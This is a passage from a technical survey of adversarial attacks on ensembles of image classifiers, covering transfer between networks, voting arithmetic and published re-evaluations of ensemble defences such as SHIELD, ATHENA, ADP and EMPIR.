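where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Similar gradients therefore make transfer easy. But when Liu and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks, they found cosines close to zero, although most examples made on one network fooled the others.

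A cosine close to zero can still matter in so many dimensions. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A change whose cosine with B's gradient is 0.05 would raise B's loss almost 20 times as fast as a typical random change. Liu and colleagues instead explain transfer by the networks' decision boundaries. They changed a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and the regions where the five networks gave the right label nearly coincided. Along the gradient, all three ResNets first changed their label to "orange".

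Transfer is often better in one direction than in the other, so aligned decision boundaries cannot fully explain it. GoogLeNet correctly classified 11% of the examples made on ResNet-152, while ResNet-152 correctly classified 39% of those made on GoogLeNet. These attacks were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 of the 255 colour steps, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows at most 8.

### The arithmetic of a vote

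Suppose three members with equal weights take a hard vote on an altered image that fools each of them independently with probability $q$. The probability that it fools at least two is

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

At $q = 0.4$ this probability is 0.352, so the vote is slightly safer than a single member. At $q = 0.6$ it is 0.648, so the vote is less safe. The two are equally safe at $q = 0.5$. Adding members strengthens both effects, and with eleven the probabilities are 0.247 and 0.753.

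Members that share weaknesses do not fail independently. In the simplest case, all three succeed or fail together on half the images and independently on the rest. At $q = 0.4$, the altered image fools a majority with probability 0.376. If the members always fail together, the probability is 0.4, the same as for a single member, so correlation of this kind only removes the benefit of voting.

Other patterns of failure can make the vote less safe than any one member. Suppose 60% of the altered images each fool exactly two of the three members, with every pair equally common, and the other 40% fool none. Each member fails on 40% of the images, but the majority fails on 60%. If instead 90% of the images fool exactly one member and 10% fool all three, with each member fooled equally often, each still fails on 40%, but the majority fails on 10%. The members' individual accuracies therefore don't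 determine how safe the vote is. An attacker who knows the ensemble will aim for the first pattern, since fooling the third member gains nothing more.

The ensemble is more vulnerable when the attacker has a copy of one member. If an attack fools that member, it only has to fool one of the other two to deprive the correct class of its majority. If the transfer rate to each of them is $t$ and their failures are independent, the attack does this with probability $1 - (1-t)^2$, which is below one half only if $t$ is below about 0.29. For the VGG11 networks, with a transfer rate of 52%, the probability is 0.77. For the ResNet-18s, with a rate of 90%, it is at least 0.9 however the failures are correlated. Some defences therefore train their members so that attacks transfer less easily between them.

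### When the members choose different wrong classes

An ensemble can output the correct label even when most of its members are fooled. If five members vote with equal weights and three are fooled into choosing dog, frog and truck, the two that correctly choose cat win. If three members have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first member's correct label wins when the other two choose different wrong labels.

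Soft votes have the same property. Suppose that, for an image of a cat, one member gives cat a probability of 0.5 and dog and frog 0.2 each, while two fooled members give cat 0.3 each. If both fooled members give dog 0.6, the equal average is 0.47 for dog and 0.37 for cat, so the ensemble wrongly predicts dog. If instead one gives dog 0.6 and frog 0.05, and the other gives frog 0.6 and dog 0.05, dog and frog average 0.28 each and the ensemble correctly predicts cat.

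Attackers can try to steer all the members towards one class with a targeted attack. Such an attack succeeds only if the network gives the label that the attacker chose. When Liu and colleagues made targeted examples on a single ImageNet network, another network gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time. An attack made on one network therefore often produces errors that differ between members, which helps a vote, although the three ResNets that all chose "orange" show that untargeted errors can coincide.

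### An early ensemble defence

*Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2017) proposed combining models as a defence in its own right. The ensembles averaged the probabilities of ten small convolutional networks with equal weights, so none of the gain came from fitted weights. Strauss and colleagues built the networks in four ways. The first varied only the random starting parameters. The second also varied the design slightly, for instance by adding a layer. The third trained each network on images drawn at random with replacement, so each was trained on about 63% of the training set. The fourth added Gaussian noise to the training images.

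Strauss and colleagues used two attacks, FGSM and an iterated version with eight steps and no random start. They computed each attack from the gradient of one ensemble member, and again from the average of all ten members' gradients. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with L-infinity budgets of 0.03 for FGSM and 0.02 for the iterated attack. They attacked the single network in each row directly.

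| Attack | Difference between members | Single network | Ensemble, attack on one member | Ensemble, attack on all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Starting parameters | 17.78 | 45.38 | 33.02 |
| FGSM | Design | 16.43 | 43.39 | 31.40 |
| FGSM | Training images | 18.22 | 47.88 | 35.71 |
| FGSM | Added noise | 29.66 | 60.97 | 47.07 |
| Iterated | Starting parameters | 11.92 | 52.32 | 68.26 |
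| Iterated | Design | 11.39 | 52.59 | 67.68 |
| Iterated | Training images | 12.80 | 56.15 | 71.66 |
| Iterated | Added noise | 30.76 | 67.35 | 72.77 |

Averaging networks that differed only in their starting parameters raised clean accuracy from 79.84% for a single network to 84.48% for the ensemble. Under the iterated attack on one member, the ensemble had 52.32% accuracy, compared with 11.92% for a single network under attack. This 40-point gain combines the effect of averaging with the attacker's loss of information, since the attacker had full access to the single network but only to a tenth of the ensemble. Training on noisy images helped even without an ensemble, raising the single network's accuracy under attack to 30.76%.

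The iterated attack on all ten members should have been stronger than the attack on one, but it left accuracy 16 points higher, at 68.26% against 52.32%. The result was similar on MNIST, with 88.75% against 65.18%. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients point towards different peaks in the loss and block one another. The step size would make this worse. Eight steps of 0.0025 add up to the limit of 0.02, so a colour value reaches it only by moving in the same direction every time, and a single reversal leaves it at 0.015. The attack also averaged the gradients of ten separate losses instead of using the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction. Because the attack on one member did more damage, the 68.26% reflects a poor search, and the ensemble's robust accuracy at this perturbation limit is at most 52.32%.

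Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple attacks. They report that their ensemble of networks trained on resampled images was more accurate than an adversarially trained network under the iterated attack, at 71.66% compared with 31.07%. But the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline. It was trained on FGSM examples rather than PGD examples, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM was 17.78%, the same as the undefended network's.

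The one-member attack is still a useful minimum test, and it was also used to evaluate the later CEAR defence. However, it does not measure security against someone who attacks several networks together.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one, so they attacked an ensemble of surrogates. With $p_{i,y}$ as the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the correct class $y$, and surrogate weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, the attacker searches for an altered image $x'$ that achieves

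$$\max_{x'} \; \log\left(1 - \sum_i \alpha_i \, p_{i,y}(x')\right)$$

The weights are those of the attacker's own ensemble and need not match the defender's. Liu and colleagues used equal weights for all the surrogates. In each of 100 rounds, they computed an update for every surrogate and added the sum of these updates to the image.

They made adversarial examples on four of their five ImageNet networks and tested them on the fifth, using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. The next table compares the fifth network's accuracy under this attack with its accuracy under the most damaging attack made on a single network.

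| Target network | Best single surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 13% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 19% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 5% | 5% |

The joint attack did this with smaller changes, about 17 colour steps instead of 22 or 23. It also made targeted attacks practical. Unseen networks assigned the attacker's chosen label to 11% to 46% of the images, compared with at most 4% when the attack used one surrogate. An ensemble that relies on its members choosing different wrong classes loses much of that protection against a joint targeted attack.

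A single step along the combined gradient worked much less well. If four gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each. A first step along this average therefore raises each network's loss only half as fast as a step along that network's own gradient, and the attacker needs more rounds to find a direction that works against all the networks.

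Attacks built on surrogate ensembles also broke defences. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) averaged the logits of four undefended ImageNet networks with equal weights, and smoothed the gradient so that the perturbation depended less on the exact position of objects. Its strongest attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, although it was not designed for any particular one.

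Liu and colleagues compared one surrogate with four and tested nothing in between, so these experiments do not show how quickly success grows with each additional surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues found no gain when they attacked their own defended networks through three surrogates together instead of one at a time. The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the number. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) used single surrogates on ImageNet at 16/255 and measured the error rate of four unseen networks. The average error was 44.0% with a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 76.0% with an adversarially trained one. Randomly resizing the image at each step raised the error to 58.6% with the standard surrogate but lowered it to 65.7% with the adversarially trained one.

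Jiang and Chen suggest, as a possible explanation, not a finding, that adversarial training aligns gradients with meaningful features that different designs share. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the order was reversed, with a standard ResNet-18 fooling two standard targets 83.9% of the time and two adversarially trained surrogates fooling them only 29.1% and 24.9% of the time. A test that uses one surrogate can therefore greatly understate what an attacker could do with a better one. Jiang and Chen leave surrogate ensembles for future work.

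### Training one classifier on other models' adversarial examples

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017, produces a single classifier rather than a voting ensemble. Other models supply some of the training examples.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced half the images in each training batch with one-step adversarial examples, generated alternately from the network in training and from one or more fixed networks. This method is meant to reduce the gradient masking that one-step adversarial training can cause, because the network in training cannot change the gradients of the fixed networks. They then attacked the trained network with examples from three networks not used in training, applying five attack methods to each of the three and to all three together.

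Tramèr and colleagues ran their main tests on Inception v3 and the larger Inception ResNet v2, two ImageNet designs from Google, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. An undefended Inception v3 misclassified 51.2% of images under the worst of the 20 transferred attacks. Ordinary one-step adversarial training reduced this to 40.8%. Training with examples from two fixed networks reduced it to 34.0%, and adding a third network reduced it only to 33.4%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and little from the variety of the examples. Error on clean images rose from 22.0% to 23.6% with two fixed networks and to 24.2% with three. The classifiers also had no useful resistance to an iterated white-box attack.

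The best of these models, an Inception ResNet v2, had an error of at most 27.0% on transferred attacks. It came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition that tested defences against other teams' attacks. In the final round, the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy across the attacks but fell to 11.8% on some of them. Another entry had the highest worst-case accuracy, with at least 53.6% on every attack. It randomly altered images before passing them to the released Inception ResNet v2.

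Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a classifier that resists the attacks from its fixed networks has bounded error against a future transfer attack, provided that the new attack is not much stronger on average. Stronger attacks soon appeared. In a note added in April 2020, they report that the best transfer attack by then reduced the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22% at 16/255. The lowest accuracy reported earlier, at almost the same budget, was 73% (an error of 27.0%). The new attack used the shortcut connections inside residual networks to produce gradients that transfer better. The note adds that adversarial training with multi-step attacks had superseded their method, even against attackers who cannot see the model.

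### Counting the weaknesses that models share

A pairwise transfer rate measures how often two networks fail together, but not how many attacks it takes to break a large group. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed a measure of the latter, called systemic adversarial robustness. For a given image, it is the smallest number of altered versions that together fool a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. If it takes three altered images to fool 17 of 20 models, the score at 85% coverage is 3/20, or 0.15. If every model needs its own altered image, the score is 17/20, or 0.85.

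Finding the smallest number of images that together fool a chosen share of the models is computationally hard, so the number is estimated by building the set one image at a time. The procedure runs PGD on the average loss of all the models, removes the models that the resulting image fools, and repeats the attack on the remaining models until it reaches the chosen share. The result is an upper bound, because a better search might need fewer images.

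One experiment compared three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. The first contained small networks that differed only in their random seed. The second also varied the training images and regularisation, and the third added convolutional networks of several designs. At an L-infinity budget of 0.05, fooling the third pool took substantially more distinct attacks than fooling the others, and that pool kept an advantage at larger budgets. This supports mixing designs rather than seeds, but the models in the third pool were also more accurate, with a mean clean accuracy of 99.2% against 98.0% in the first. Some of the advantage may therefore come from models that are harder to fool on their own.

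In a second experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the designs fixed. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, used it to label 240,000 more images of digits, and trained the 20 models in the most varied pool further on those labels. The number of attacks needed for 85% coverage fell substantially, while the success rate against individual models hardly changed. They found a similar decline in pools of language models trained on a shared teacher's outputs. Ensemble members that look different and score equally well individually can thus acquire common weaknesses from their training labels.

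The models in these pools did not vote. To defeat a hard vote among 20 equally weighted members, an attacker needs a single image that fools enough of them at once, not several images that each fool a few. A score of 1/20 at 55% coverage means that one image fools 11 members, so the correct class loses its majority. The ensemble then gives the right label only if the fooled members split their votes among several wrong classes.

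## Attacks on the whole ensemble by someone who knows it

An attacker who has copies of every member and knows the ensemble weights can search directly for an image that fools the combined prediction, without having to rely on transfer. The voting rule determines how they search.

### A soft vote is one differentiable function

Each member's logits are differentiable functions of the image, so any weighted sum of them is differentiable too. If the ensemble averages logits, its logit for class $k$ and the gradient of that logit are

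$$z_k(x) = \sum_m w_m \, z_{m,k}(x) \qquad\qquad \nabla_x z_k = \sum_m w_m \, \nabla_x z_{m,k}$$

An attacker can treat the ensemble as one large network whose last layer takes a fixed weighted sum of the members' outputs. Ordinary training software computes the gradient, and PGD or AutoAttack runs without modification. With ten members of equal size, each step of the attack takes about ten times as much computation as it would against a single member.

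Averaged probabilities are differentiable as well. Let $L_m = -\log p_{m,y}$ be the loss of member $m$ on the correct class $y$. The gradient of the ensemble's cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_m r_m \, \nabla_x L_m \qquad \text{with} \qquad r_m = \frac{w_m \, p_{m,y}}{\sum_j w_j \, p_{j,y}}$$

If three equally weighted members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, their shares $r_m$ are 0.56, 0.25 and 0.19. As the attack lowers one member's probability, that member's share falls and the attack focuses more on members that still favour the correct class. Strauss and colleagues gave all ten loss gradients the same share throughout, so their attack could keep altering the image to fool members it had already fooled.

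A very confident member contributes almost nothing to this gradient. With two classes, the gradient of $L_m$ is $-(1 - p_{m,y})$ times the gradient of the member's logit margin. The sum therefore weights each margin gradient in proportion to $w_m \, p_{m,y}(1 - p_{m,y})$. The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a member with a probability of 0.5 and 0.001 for one with a probability of 0.999, so the second has 250 times less influence on the attack's direction. If all the members are extremely confident, PGD can stall, as it can on a single network. The attacker can avoid this by using the members' logits, as long as they judge success by the ensemble's real output.

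### A smooth substitute for the hard vote

A count of votes gives PGD no gradient to follow, so the attacker searches with a smooth substitute, often the averaged probabilities or logits, and then checks the result against the real vote. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) uses a closer approximation to the vote, dividing each member's logits by a temperature of 0.1 before the softmax. If a member classifies images as dog or cat and its logit for dog is higher by 0.5, the ordinary softmax gives dog a probability of 0.62. The lower temperature raises this to 0.993, which is almost a full vote, and the function still has a slope for PGD to follow. That slope quickly approaches zero as the gap between the logits widens, so PGD gets less guidance on members that are far from changing their label.

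An attack on the averaged probabilities of a three-member ensemble pushes all three members towards an error, although two are enough for a wrong majority. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, so a loss based on averaged probabilities is not consistent against a majority vote. They still recommend trying the simplest loss first, and it was enough against the one majority vote they tested.

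### How far the decision boundary can move

Even when the attacker has the exact gradient, an ensemble could be harder to fool than its members, because a change that hurts one member may hardly affect another. To get an idea of the possible gain, suppose there are two classes, the ensemble averages logits, and each member's margin is a linear function of the image. All members have the same margin $\mu$ on a given image. Their margin gradients $g_m$ all have length $G$, and the cosine of the angle between any two gradients is $c$.

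A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin of member $m$ to $\mu + g_m \cdot \delta$. The quickest way to bring this to zero is to move directly against $g_m$, so the member's decision boundary lies at an L2 distance of $\mu / G$. The ensemble's margin is the weighted average

$$\mu + \left(\sum_m w_m \, g_m\right) \cdot \delta$$

and its boundary lies at $\mu$ divided by the length of the averaged gradient. To find that length, write $S = \sum_m w_m^2$. Because the weights sum to one, the products of different members' weights sum to $1 - S$, and each of these products comes with a factor of $c$:

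$$\left\| \sum_m w_m \, g_m \right\|^2 = G^2\left(S + c(1 - S)\right) = G^2\left(c + (1-c)S\right)$$

The distance to the boundary is therefore larger than a single member's by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)\sum_m w_m^2}}$$

The table shows this factor for three members with two sets of weights, and its limit under equal weighting as the number of members grows.

| Cosine between gradients | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Very many equal members |
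|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.51 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Equal weights minimise the sum of their squares, so under these assumptions unequal weights can only reduce the gain. The angle between the gradients matters more than the weights. Lowering the cosine from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the factor from 1.22 to 1.41, while switching from unequal to equal weights at a cosine of 0.5 adds only 0.04.

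Gains of this size would not protect undefended networks at the usual budget of 8/255. The ordinary ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues had zero accuracy at 4/255. If combining three such networks moved every decision boundary 1.73 times as far away, the ensemble's accuracy would be zero at about 6.9/255, which is still below the usual budget.

### Where real networks depart from the linear case

The formula uses L2 distance, while most of the experiments below use an L-infinity budget. For a linear margin, the L-infinity distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Suppose three members each rely on different pixels and their gradients have equal sums of absolute values. The gradients are at right angles, so the L2 distance grows by a factor of 1.73, but the L-infinity distance stays the same because the attacker can change every pixel by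 the full budget and so attack all three members at once.

Members also have unequal margins. Suppose two members have gradients of length one at right angles to each other, and margins of 3 and 1. The first member alone tolerates an L2 change of 3, but an equal average tolerates only 2.83. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 raise this to 3.16. Equal weights are therefore best only when the members are about equally hard to fool.

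In an untargeted attack on a ten-class classifier, the attacker needs to cross only the nearest of nine decision boundaries. An ensemble that moves the other eight further away but leaves the nearest where it was is no harder to attack this way.

The biggest difference between real networks and the formula is that real networks are nonlinear. Their gradients at the original image describe only the first small step, so PGD computes new ones in every round. If three equally weighted gradients had pairwise cosines of −0.5, they would cancel out, and the formula would put the boundary infinitely far away. With real networks, the attacker would change the image slightly and find a nonzero gradient again. The gradients of Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to each other, yet 100 rounds of search on four of the networks produced changes that nearly always fooled the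 fifth. A low cosine therefore doesn't prove that an ensemble is robust, and only an attack on the ensemble itself can measure its robustness.

### Combining defences that are weak on their own

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. Most of the defences they tested try to detect and reject altered images, so an attacker must both change the label and avoid detection. He and colleagues drew 100 test images from each dataset, kept those the classifier labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest L2 change that would do both.

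The first defence, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. The second uses 21 classifiers on MNIST. One of them, the generalist, covers all ten digits, and the other 20, the specialists, each cover only some. Half of the specialists cover digits that classifiers often confuse under attack, and the rest cover the remaining digits. The defence treats an image as suspicious if agreement among the classifiers is low. For the last defence, He and colleagues combined three published detectors that had not been designed to work together, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it.

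| Combined defence | Dataset | Average L2 change without defence | With the combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Generalist and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded for every image. All the combinations made the attacker use larger changes, but He and colleagues found little sign that combining defences was the reason. On MNIST, reducing the colours to black and white alone raised the average change to 3.86. On CIFAR-10, colour reduction alone required an average change of 0.945, more than the full system's 0.601. An image that passes the combined check will usually fool the classifier after colour reduction too, so the attack on colour reduction alone probably missed the smallest changes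 that would have worked.

To fool the specialists, the attacker added up the losses of every classifier trained to recognise the target digit. The classifiers then voted unanimously for the wrong digit. The required change to the image was 81% larger than for a single classifier, but this probably overstates the protection, because the attack had to get the image classified as a randomly chosen digit, whereas the baseline attack seems to have been free to aim for any wrong one.

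He and colleagues also measured how often an image made to pass one detector passed the others. Images made against the detector of Gong and colleagues passed that of Metzen and colleagues 43% of the time, and images made against Metzen's detector passed Gong's 51% of the time. Both kinds passed the detector of Feinman and colleagues more than 90% of the time, but images made against Feinman's detector passed the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. The weakest detector in such a group adds very little, since images made against the stronger ones usually pass it too.

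Outside image recognition, *CARE* (2024) similarly reports that simple model ensembles did not withstand adaptive attackers on four security datasets.

### SHIELD and what each piece of knowledge is worth

The ImageNet defence SHIELD, published in 2018, takes a majority vote among four ResNet-50 networks. Its designers retrained four copies of one trained network on photographs saved at different JPEG qualities. JPEG compression discards fine detail and might discard a perturbation with it. SHIELD also compresses each incoming image, choosing the quality at random for every block. Its designers had tested it only against an attacker who did not know there was a defence.

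Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), several of whom had worked on SHIELD, repeated the test with better-informed attackers in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. Their attack replaced the JPEG step with a smooth approximation, averaged over all four JPEG qualities to deal with SHIELD's random choice among them, and used the members' averaged logits in place of the vote. They ran 20 rounds of PGD at 16/255 on 1,000 photographs, targeting the class to which the attacked model gave the lowest probability.

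| What the attacker has | Accuracy | Attacks that reach the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | |
| The network design only | 38.1% | 0% |
| The design, the defence and one substitute network | 30.3% | 0% |
| The design, the defence and four substitute networks | 21.4% | 0% |
| One of the four members | 20.3% | |
| All four members | 1.7% | 64.3% |

A copy of one genuine member helped the attacker about as much as four substitutes trained for the purpose. The remaining three members then protected only a fifth of the images. With copies of all four members, the attacker left 17 of the 1,000 photographs correctly labelled, despite pursuing a harder goal than misclassification alone.

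Cornelius and colleagues suspected that four models derived from one network would share too many weaknesses, so they trained four others from scratch. The average cosine similarity between two members' parameters fell from 0.64 to 0.42, and the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen label fell from 64.3% to 48.9%. Accuracy under the same attack rose only from 1.7% to 2.2%, so the new members did almost nothing to preserve correct labels. The researchers conclude that less correlated members make SHIELD more robust, which is true if the harm comes from one particular wrong label, for instance when an intruder must pass for a specific employee.

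They also found a fault in the original experiments. The evaluation code cropped each photograph to its centre, a step intended only for training, and the attack did not account for this cropping. Further tests showed that the cropping was responsible for a significant part of the robustness reported in 2018.

### ATHENA's case for many weak defences

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, accept that small groups of weak defences are easy to defeat, but argue that large and varied groups are not. They built 22 members for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and 72 for MNIST. Each member rotates, shifts, denoises, compresses or otherwise transforms the image before classifying it, and was trained on images transformed in the same way. Meng and colleagues hoped that at least some of the transformations would disrupt any given perturbation.

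ATHENA did well against attacks computed on an undefended network. Under one such attack, which alters a few influential pixels, a randomly chosen member misclassified 52.25% of the images and an adversarially trained network misclassified 50.4%. Averaging all the members' logits reduced the error to 34.64%. However, these attackers knew nothing about the ensemble, so the comparison gives ATHENA an advantage over adversarial training, which is designed to resist direct attacks.

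For a white-box test, Meng and colleagues used a greedy attack on the majority vote of the 22 members. The attack picks a member that still gives the right label, takes one FGSM step of size 0.01 against it, and checks which members the new image fools. It repeats this until it has fooled enough members or the change exceeds a limit, set as a fraction of the image's L2 norm. At a limit of 0.05, 7.4% of the 500 attacked images fooled the ensemble, and the average across all 500 was about one member fooled per image. At 0.275, 71.8% fooled the ensemble, and the average was about 18 members.

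The low success rate at the smaller limit reflects a weak attack. On an image whose colour values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, one FGSM step of 0.01 already covers a distance of 0.02, so the attacker could take only a handful of steps to fool a majority of 22 members. Each step also followed the gradient of a single member and could undo progress made against others. An attack that follows the members' summed losses in every round would probably be more effective within the same distance. He and colleagues used such a sum to attack the specialists, although they looked for the smallest successful change instead of staying within a fixed limit. Meng and colleagues attacked the members' average, and their success rate grew as the attacker gained access to more members. But their attack averaged over random rotations, shifts and noise, while the members also rely on other transformations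 such as denoising and compression.

Meng and colleagues point out that a strong attack takes time and leaves visible traces. The strongest greedy attack needed 34 seconds per image, 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended network, which would matter only to an attacker who had to alter images in real time. On MNIST, an added detector caught 89.8% of the adversarial images. The detector used a method from Feinman and colleagues, which was the easiest to evade of the three that He and colleagues combined on CIFAR-10. The greedy attack was not designed to avoid detection, so the 89.8% figure does not apply to an attacker who knows about the detector.

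ATHENA's results therefore support the claim that many transformations hinder attacks developed on other models. They do not show whether an ensemble of 22 or 72 members would withstand a well-designed white-box attack.

### Three ensembles attacked again in 2020

By 2020, almost every new defence came with a test that its designers called adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, three of them ensembles, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using only known techniques. They chose the defences in advance, so they did not pick these failures from a larger set of attempts.

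One ensemble gave each member a different yes-or-no question about the image. Every class had its own pattern of answers, and the ensemble predicted the class whose pattern was closest to the members' outputs. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, where a message stays readable even if some digits are wrong. The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, which is about 8/255, and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure is impossible for a real defence, because a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey.

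The code squashed each member's output into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice, which ruined the gradient through rounding errors. Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps and used a loss based on the margin, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, started five times from random points, and kept any adversarial example found along the way. Accuracy fell below 5%.

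The second ensemble, ADP, trains its members together and favours different predictions for the wrong classes. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a budget of 0.01. Nothing in ADP should mask gradients, but the original attack took only ten steps, each one-tenth of the budget, so a colour value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages.

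| Attack on ADP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test, 10 rounds | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 rounds | 20% |
| 250 rounds | 10% |
| Three random starts | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The different attack repeated | 0% |

The stronger attack works in the opposite direction from PGD, starting from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already mislabels and moving along the decision boundary towards the original. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, and Amini and colleagues' undefended network had only 4.86% accuracy at 2/255. ADP's whole apparent advantage at this budget thus came from an attack that had stopped too early.

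EMPIR, the last of the three, takes a majority vote among networks of different numerical precision. One uses full precision, and the other two store their parameters and activations in two or four bits. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD against the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The original test had reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, more than three times as large.

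Tramèr and colleagues claim only that these evaluations failed to show a benefit, not that ensemble methods are worthless. None of the three successful attacks needed a new algorithm. The testers had to read the code, remove numerical obstacles and let the search run until it stopped improving.

### Reweighting the members during the attack

Later ensembles tried to make their members' gradients point in different directions, which makes PGD on the combined loss less efficient because the gradients partly cancel out. Softmax also shrinks the gradients of the most confident members. Yu and colleagues found that even AutoAttack considerably overestimated the robustness of such ensembles.

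The MORA attack changes how much each member's gradient counts during the search. These attack weights are separate from the ensemble weights, which stay fixed and still determine the prediction. In every round, MORA compares the ensemble's output with each member's to estimate how easy that member is to attack, and steers the next step accordingly. It also uses several improvements from other attacks, such as momentum, a schedule of shrinking steps and targeting several wrong classes.

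Changing the gradient can improve an attack because the true gradient gives the steepest direction only for a tiny step, while an attack takes many steps and only the final result matters. A member whose output is hard to change at first may become easy to change once the image has been altered, or the attack may succeed without fooling it. When Yu and colleagues attacked ensembles of eight members that average logits, MORA often succeeded while most of the members still gave the right answer. A few members with large errors outweighed the others, so a defence that counts how many members an attack fools can miss attacks of this kind.

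Yu and colleagues tested several ensemble defences, including ADP and three newer ones, with averaged probabilities, averaged logits and hard votes. Most had 0% or nearly 0% accuracy under MORA at a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. MORA also often needed far fewer rounds than other attacks. A budget of 0.02 is about 5/255, less than the 8/255 at which the best adversarially trained networks keep more than 70% of their accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues summarise the field by saying that no other design choice rivals adversarial training for robustness.

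### An ensemble inside a single network

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an ensemble whose members are layers of one network. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes its three components. The defence first makes several copies of the image, shrinks each to a different resolution, adds random noise, enlarges it to the original size and adds noise again. The network receives the copies as a single stack, and small additional classifiers predict a label from several of its intermediate layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines their logits, which is meant to be more robust than averaging them.

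This design takes less computation than running several full networks, but its members are less separate than those of an ordinary ensemble. They all receive the same stack of copies, and the later layers compute their predictions from the output of the earlier ones. An attack that distorts an early feature can therefore affect every prediction computed from it.

The noise and the combination rule also make the defence hard to test. An attack has to average each gradient over many random draws and backpropagate through the rescaling. If CrossMax gives poor gradients, the attack also has to replace it with something smoother, such as the mean of the logits. Tramèr and colleagues showed how much such steps can matter for a related defence, which mixes an image with 15 others in turn and averages one network's logits over the mixtures. Its designers reported about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at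 8/255 under an adaptive attack, compared with 42.5% for the same adversarially trained network without mixing. Their attack averaged perturbations from separate failed searches. When Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over the mixtures in every round, accuracy fell to 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points above the figure reported without mixing.

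## Training members to resist attacks and to fail differently

Before anyone sets the weights, training can make an ensemble's individual members harder to fool, or make them disagree under attack, so that an image that fools one member is less likely to fool the others. Nearly all the studies below weight the members equally, so the gains they report come from averaging and training, not from the choice of weights.

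### Disagreeing about the wrong classes: ADP

In 2019 Pang and colleagues proposed ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), which lets the members agree on the correct class but rewards them for dividing the remaining probability differently. For example, suppose two members each assign a probability of 0.6 to the correct class, cat. One gives dog 0.3 and frog 0.1, and the other reverses these. ADP drops the correct class, scales each member's remaining probabilities to a vector of length one, and puts the vectors side by side in a matrix $V$. Its measure of diversity is the determinant of $V^\top V$, which is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two members, this equals one minus the square of the cosine between their vectors, which is 0.6 here, so the diversity is 0.64. It would be zero if both members divided the remaining probability in the same proportions, and one if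 they gave it to entirely different classes.

As Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, describe it, the training loss combines the members' own cross-entropies $L_m$ with two rewards:

$$\sum_m L_m - \alpha H(\bar p) - \beta \log \det\left(V^\top V\right)$$

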